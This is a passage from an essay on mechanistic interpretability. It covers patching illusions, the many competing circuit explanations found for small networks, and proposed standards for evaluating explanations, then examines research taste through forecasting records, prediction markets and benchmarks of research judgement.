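*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) proposed a mechanism for this mismatch. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, with activations (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Nothing later in the model uses the first coordinate, but changing the second could change the answer.

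A researcher now patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, giving B the same position along it as A. The two positions differ by √2, so B's activations become

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, and the model changes its answer. The patch took the difference between the prompts from a coordinate that has no effect and used it to switch on a route that the model uses on neither prompt. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the model represents this difference along the diagonal.

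Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in real language models, in a task about names and in factual recall. They also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit, so an edit can succeed in a layer that does not store the fact. But they do not reject the method altogether. In the name task, they also found a direction that the model uses, and confirmed its role with further experiments.

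Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov et al.'s definition. They attributed the practical examples of illusions to the way Makelov et al. had trained and evaluated the patches. They also argued that their own explanations still allowed researchers to predict and control the model. The two groups disagree partly about what an explanation is for, since an edit that reliably changes behaviour may be useful even if it works through a pathway the model does not normally use.

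### Thousands of explanations for one network

A network's behaviour may have many equally good explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. One can compute it as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". These methods agree on all four possible inputs but use different intermediate steps.

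The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where changing the network's activations had exactly the effect each algorithm implied. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the number of neurons per hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

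Testing more inputs cannot decide between the explanations here, because XOR has only four inputs and every explanation predicts all four outputs correctly. Correct predictions support an explanation over a rival only if the rival would have predicted incorrectly, as in Stander and colleagues' test of the rival accounts of group operations.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid interpretations, at least up to four gates, and a language model has to do far more. But the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give identical predictions.

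### Proposed standards

In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, drew on the philosophy of science for ways to choose between rival explanations. They treat falsifiability as a condition of entry, so an account that yields no testable predictions is not a mechanistic explanation at all. They then compare explanations by a list of virtues. Two of these, accuracy and fruitfulness, closely match the distinction between accommodation and prediction:

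accuracy = P(data used to build the explanation | explanation)

fruitfulness = P(data not available at the time | explanation)

They also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

This resembles Akaike's score, with complexity in place of the number of parameters. It penalises an explanation when a researcher adds an exception for every result that doesn't fit.

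By these standards, SAEs are falsifiable but at risk of being ad hoc, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear reason. Circuit explanations do well on cause and effect, but researchers usually study each circuit separately and have few general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs most highly, which use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy. Jaburi helped develop this method. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

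In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three standards and score four families of methods against them. One family is concept bottleneck models, networks that must identify concepts chosen by experts before they answer.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
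| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The scores are judgements rather than measurements. The low score for attention is hard to reconcile with the bracket experiment, in which attention patterns predicted behaviour on new strings.

Lee and colleagues use an imaginary translation model to explain why prediction matters. In its training text, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could therefore represent either "doctor" or "man", and both labels fit the training text. Only the "doctor" label would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Finding out whether the model has this bias requires sentences that separate the two, such as one about a man who is not a doctor.

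### Thresholds fixed in advance

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set numerical thresholds before analysing his results, by his own account. He studied a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that keeps track of nested brackets, and wrote a specification that gave each part of the network a role. His four thresholds were:

- a difference in behaviour below 0.0001, on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities
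- a mismatch in the weights below 0.001
- a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of patching single components
- a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of deleting them

The difference in behaviour was 0.000174, which McCann reported as a near miss without relaxing the threshold. The specification passed the other three tests, but he calls those passes trivial. He had built it from the network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. For the two correlations, he had planned to predict the effects with a quick gradient-based approximation, but in three of five networks its predictions were negatively correlated with the results. He replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by mathematical identity, apart from rounding. Fixing a threshold in advance gives little protection if the researcher can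 still change the measure it applies to.

The harder test was whether the specification also described four networks trained from different starting points. Three of the four met the threshold for behaviour, but the mismatch in the weights was more than 250 times the limit, and the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. An explanation can therefore describe what a second network does and still be wrong about how the network's parts contribute to that behaviour.

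McCann proposed that these failures occur because the networks hold the same features in rotated coordinates. An SAE trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would. After he rotated the activations to fit, it explained 97 to 99 per cent of their variation. In nine models with 70 million parameters, the figure was 85 to 99 per cent. But in the small network, random noise with the same mean and covariance scored 94 to 98 per cent, so the activations may have a similar overall shape without containing the same features.

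### Disagreement about the goal

Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect networks to contain explanations that people can recover. They reason that a network can do well on new data only if it has picked up regularities in the world, and that the structure it forms in doing so is already an implicit explanation of its behaviour. They accept that some networks merely memorise or rely on crude heuristics. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

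Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms is misguided. They see a large model as a complex system, like a brain or the weather, and see little reason to think its behaviour reduces to mechanisms simple enough for a person to grasp. They would rather start by studying how patterns of activity across the whole network relate to behaviour. They would expect failures when researchers extend an explanation to new inputs, whereas an optimist can answer that researchers have not yet found the right explanation.

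Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has taken a more pragmatic position, partly because of its own results with SAEs. In March 2025 the team reported on using probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Probes limited to about 20 SAE features fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds. The team then made SAE research a lower priority. In a separate study of more than a hundred classification tasks, Subhash Kantamneni, Nanda and others found that adding SAEs to standard methods gave no consistent advantage.

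SAEs have had some practical successes. Lee and colleagues mention a coding task in which researchers used SAE features to control how a model handled regular expressions, a notation for searching text. They also report that the features an SAE finds depend on the text used to train it, so a feature that works on chats may not work on web pages.

In December 2025, Nanda's team described a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on specific safety problems. The team proposed measuring progress on tasks with checkable results and trying simple methods before complicated ones. Its members still expect to learn useful things from a model's internals, but they think partial understanding may be enough.

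*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help to predict how a specified change to the input would affect a language model's behaviour. For Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, tools that read the model's activations gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone, both on 1,294 selected predictions and on the full set of 4,433. The researchers had more success when they trained a model to make such predictions, and the training helped most where the mechanism behind the behaviour was vague.

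## What the record says about research taste

Interpretability researchers have to make guesses about their own research as well as about networks. Before starting a project, they must judge whether the question has an answer worth having. Later, they must decide whether an odd result deserves another month's work. Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste.

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Olah defines taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he also includes choosing good ways to approach them, and contrasts taste with technique, such as skill in programming and training models. In *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda defines taste more broadly, as what guides every open-ended decision in a project, including which anomalies to pursue and which experiment would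 distinguish between two hypotheses.

Olah and Nanda both think people can learn taste, but only slowly. Testing an idea often takes months, so Olah estimates that a researcher finds out whether her ideas were good only a few times a year. Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that starts out poor and needs a lot of training data.

### Practising on cheaper feedback

Most of Olah's exercises give a researcher faster but less reliable feedback on her ideas than experiments do. She can list her ideas, ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ratings she disagrees with. She can also watch for other people trying ideas she once had, and compare their results with what she expected.

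Nanda advises researchers to write down what they expect before pursuing an idea, and to review afterwards what they got wrong and why. He also advises students to predict a mentor's answer, and the reasons for it, before asking which of two experiments to run, and to guess a paper's methods and results before reading it.

A student who learns to predict her mentor's ratings will pick up the mentor's mistakes along with the good judgement. Olah has another exercise that may help, in which researchers ask where their own community's taste has been wrong in recent years and try to make the best case for a rival school.

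### Choosing, guessing and recognising

These definitions combine at least three abilities: choosing a fruitful question, guessing how an experiment will turn out, and recognising a good explanation. Someone could be good at one and poor at the others. A record of forecasts directly measures how well someone guesses results. It measures how well they choose questions only if they say in advance that a line of research will be fruitful, and checking that prediction may take years.

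Forecasts cannot measure how well a researcher recognises a correct explanation, because the explanation comes after the observation. The best evidence is whether the explanations a researcher accepted hold up in later tests. Nanda recognised rotation in the weights of a network that added numbers, and that explanation passed demanding checks. He and his colleagues then concluded that networks trained on other mathematical groups were multiplying matrices, but later researchers rejected or revised that explanation.

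Olah and Jermyn warn that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative work. For example, some saliency maps look richly structured, but most of that structure comes from the original picture, not the network. Summary statistics can also mislead. While developing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Anthropic's researchers tried a new penalty called tanh regularisation. It looked promising in the statistics, and they discovered the mistake only when they inspected the features.

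### Ten predictions about one paper

Stephen Casper, who has long argued that interpretability tools should have to compete with other methods on practical tasks, ran an unusually clear test of prediction. On 5 May 2024, he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. The paper came out later that month, and he graded his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). Their full wording is still available in a question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

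| What the paper would contain | Probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether the inputs that activate a feature seem coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Hand-picked features turned up or down to see how the model responds | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through SAE features that beats standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
| Evidence that a model run through its SAE loses abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No |
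| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data included | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that the data did not include | 5% | No |
| Using an SAE to detect anomalies it was never trained to detect | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen to suit the features found | 5% | No |

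Everything Casper had rated above 50 per cent happened, and nothing he had rated below 50 per cent did. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Casper's is 0.022, while answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

The score is less impressive than it looks because the questions were fairly easy. Casper explained at the time that he expected the first three items because earlier papers had done similar things. He doubted that Anthropic would show SAEs competing with other techniques. Anyone who assumed that the next paper would resemble the previous ones, and wouldn't show SAEs beating other methods, would have predicted all ten correctly.

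Casper also scored the paper against his expectations. It earned 1 − p for each item it contained and lost p for each item it lacked, where p was his probability:

(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74

He concluded that the paper had underperformed because three of the ten items appeared and he had expected 3.74. If the items were independent, the total would typically differ from 3.74 by about one by chance, so a shortfall of 0.74 is weak evidence that the paper was disappointing. His more substantial complaint, that Anthropic had not compared SAEs with other methods, doesn't depend on this count.

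Casper marked his own predictions, and at least one required judgement. When a commenter asked whether the paper's steering experiments counted as a practical task, he replied that they were why he had accepted the third prediction. He had rejected the predictions about fixing behaviour and making arbitrary edits because the experiments included no comparison with existing techniques. He also acknowledged that some of his earlier predictions about interpretability had been wrong, so his record is worse than these ten alone suggest.

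### Other bets

A prediction about a single paper is partly a prediction about what the team will choose to include. Anthropic may never have tried some of the items on Casper's list, or may have saved them for later. Manifold's question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* allowed a year and counted work by anyone, as long as the model was roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. It resolved as "no" in June 2025, after its creator invited objections. But a "yes" was hard to reach, since it required five of the seven missing items, and researchers could have achieved anywhere from none to four of them.

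In 2024 Nanda asked forecasters a similar question, whether SAEs would beat other methods on a practical task within the next year. The forecast was 63 per cent, which Casper thought was surprisingly low. Nanda, Subhash Kantamneni and others then published *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (2025), which tested SAEs where detecting a concept is hard, such as when there are few examples or the labels are wrong. It found no consistent advantage. One study of classifiers can't rule out success on other tasks, but the result went against the optimists. Nanda helped publish it even though it also went against what SAE researchers had hoped.

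A third question concerned the choice of problems. In December 2022 Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in interpretability, and by July 2023 it recorded existing work on 12 of them. Despite its title, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved* (2023) was about the share that would have existing work by the start of 2025, solved or not. It resolved at 14 per cent, or about 28 problems. The figure may be too low if researchers worked on a problem without anyone updating the list. Even a complete count of the problems that attracted work would not show how many deserved it.

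Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about the dangers of AI, posed the most ambitious question. He asked on Manifold, a prediction market, whether by the end of 2026 anyone would find a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower would not count, because programmers could represent such facts long before deep learning. Nor would finding an old statistical method that a model had learned. In May 2026 traders put the chance at 26 per cent.

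This is close to asking whether interpretability will produce a certain kind of unforeseen finding. A surprising discovery could still fail the test if the surprise was finding a familiar method in an unexpected place. Yudkowsky decides the result, and reasonable people could disagree about what was familiar in 2006.

### Hunches that nobody publishes

All these bets had dates and terms, so the failures are as visible as the successes. Most hunches have no dates or terms. A researcher mentions one to a colleague, tries it for a week and drops it if it doesn't work, while the hunches that work become papers.

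Suppose a researcher has 20 hunches and 4 turn out to be right. She publishes all 4, along with 2 of the 16 failures. Her readers see six hunches, four of them right, so her hit rate appears to be 67 per cent when it is really 20. In general, if h is the true hit rate, s the share of successes she publishes and f the share of failures,

published hit rate = hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

A second researcher with the same publishing habits, whose hunches are right half the time, would have a published hit rate of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125), or 89 per cent. That is only a third higher than the first researcher's, although his hunches are right two and a half times as often. If neither published any failures, both would appear to be right every time, and readers could not tell them apart. Correcting for this requires knowing f, but researchers seldom count their abandoned ideas, and hindsight bias makes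 their later estimates of those ideas unreliable.

The same problem affects advice about taste. After Olah published his exercises, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy commented that most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors, and most of his best work was on ideas everyone initially dismissed. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias. Researchers who ignored their mentors and got nowhere are less likely to give advice.

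Publication bias also affects Nanda's exercise of guessing the results in papers, and he calls papers a biased dataset for this reason. A student who always guessed that the new method would work would often be right about published papers, and would learn to expect too much from her own experiments. Nanda's advice to write down predictions about one's own projects avoids this, because those projects include the failures. He writes that people generally become convinced of their intuitions well before the intuitions are correct, and that seeing some of their exciting ideas fail tends to help.

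Some discoveries are convincing however many failures came before them. Olah and Jermyn point out that Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope would be just as good evidence if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and never mentioned them. The drawing is too detailed to be a product of chance. But it doesn't show how often Hooke made good choices about what to examine.

### Measuring judgement by agreement

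*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge research proposals, which automated safety research would require. The test had a known number of cases, so every failure was counted. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers called strong, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time.

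Random guessing would give 50 per cent, and with so few pairs the model's lead is uncertain. Sixty per cent is about 55 pairs, and random guessing would match at least that many about 4 per cent of the time.

Experienced researchers would still disagree with the preferred answer nearly a quarter of the time, even after a discussion and a filter that removed the doubtful cases. They would presumably disagree more about the pairs the filter removed. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

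A more basic limitation is that nobody ran most of the experiments to see which proposal was better, so the test measures agreement with experienced researchers, much like Olah's exercise with a mentor. The research fellowship MATS faced the same difficulty in 2026, when about 394 applicants took a test of research taste by evaluating a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings* examines whether the scores predict which applicants get ranked. Such a comparison can show whether a test picks out the people the programme prefers, but not whether those people go on to choose better problems.

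*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* tests whether models can tell beforehand which approaches will prove valuable. Its benchmark ranks papers by how quickly they accumulate citations, rather than by people's opinions of them. Citations reflect what happened after publication, but papers on fashionable topics or by famous authors tend to get more of them, and a paper may be cited because others are refuting it.

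### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which had done better on standard benchmarks. Experts in natural language processing were right 48.9 per cent of the time on pairs from their own field, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on about 6,000 such pairs and that could look up related papers was right 64.4 per cent of the time. Off-the-shelf models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance on the full test.

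The experts' result suggests that experience gives researchers little ability to predict which of two reasonable methods will work better. It doesn't mean that they know nothing about their field, because both ideas in a pair came from published work, which left out the obviously bad ideas and made the choices hard. The trained model's success fits Nanda's account of how taste develops, because the model had learned from thousands of cases with known outcomes, far more than any researcher could test in a career.

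An AI system may not need good guesses if it can test its ideas with little effort. If each idea has only a 5 per cent chance of working, testing 50 independent ideas gives a 92 per cent chance that at least one will work. But trial and error works only when a score shows whether an idea has succeeded, and someone still has to choose the problem and decide how to measure success.

### Choosing a problem without knowing the answer

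Many of the best-known findings in interpretability surprised the people who made them, which suggests that research taste is not the ability to predict results. Defenders of research taste can reply that it is mainly the ability to choose good problems, which a researcher can do without any idea of what she will find.

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are a good example. Nobody is on record as predicting them, but Elhage and colleagues had chosen to study transformers small enough to take apart. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an interview with The Inside View, Nanda said researchers had since found these heads in nearly every model they examined, including one with 70 billion parameters. He called this one of the best vindications so far of studying tiny models, but he also criticised researchers who form elegant theories about toy models and never check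 them on real ones.

Nanda described three ways he works: trying to confirm a hypothesis, trying to break it, and exploring a system he doesn't understand without much direction. Exploration had been the most productive for him. It still involves guessing, because it's hard to notice a surprise without expectations. He recommended having several hypotheses in mind while accepting that all of them are probably wrong. On this view, a failed guess can be useful if it was definite enough for the researcher to see that it had failed.

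Olah's comparison of research to a market also implies that researchers can choose problems well and still fail often. They can work on problems that everyone considers important, or try to beat the market by finding problems that others undervalue. He described his own big bet, which he said most others were not making, as the belief that people can understand neural networks if they put in enough effort. To illustrate with invented numbers, a risky project with a 10 per cent chance of a result worth 50 units has an expected value of 5, while a safe project with a 90 per cent chance of a result worth 2 has an expected value of 1.8. A researcher who always chooses the risky kind will fail about nine times in ten but still produce more value on average.

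She still needs to do some forecasting. If the risky project's chance of success is 2 per cent rather than 10 per cent, then by the same arithmetic its expected value falls to 1 and the safe project is better. She therefore has to tell a 10 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance and judge how much success would be worth, though she need not predict what she will find. With only a few projects a year, she has little opportunity to learn to tell such chances apart.

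Experienced researchers still disagree about these judgements. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has turned to practical problems, while *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the attempt to understand networks completely and argues that reports of its death "have been greatly exaggerated". Each side can cite findings that support its choice, but neither can easily show what the same people would have found had they worked on something else. Success can also be partly self-fulfilling, because a respected researcher's choice of problem attracts colleagues and money, which makes results more likely.

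The view that taste lies in choosing problems is therefore plausible, but famous discoveries alone are poor evidence for it. To test it, we would need dated lists of problems that researchers thought promising, including those they never pursued, and a record of what happened when somebody tried them. Nanda's list of 200 problems comes closest, but it is too long to show which few he would have spent a year on. Olah's exercise of watching other people try one's ideas would provide the evidence needed if researchers wrote down their expectations first and published the whole list, including the failures.
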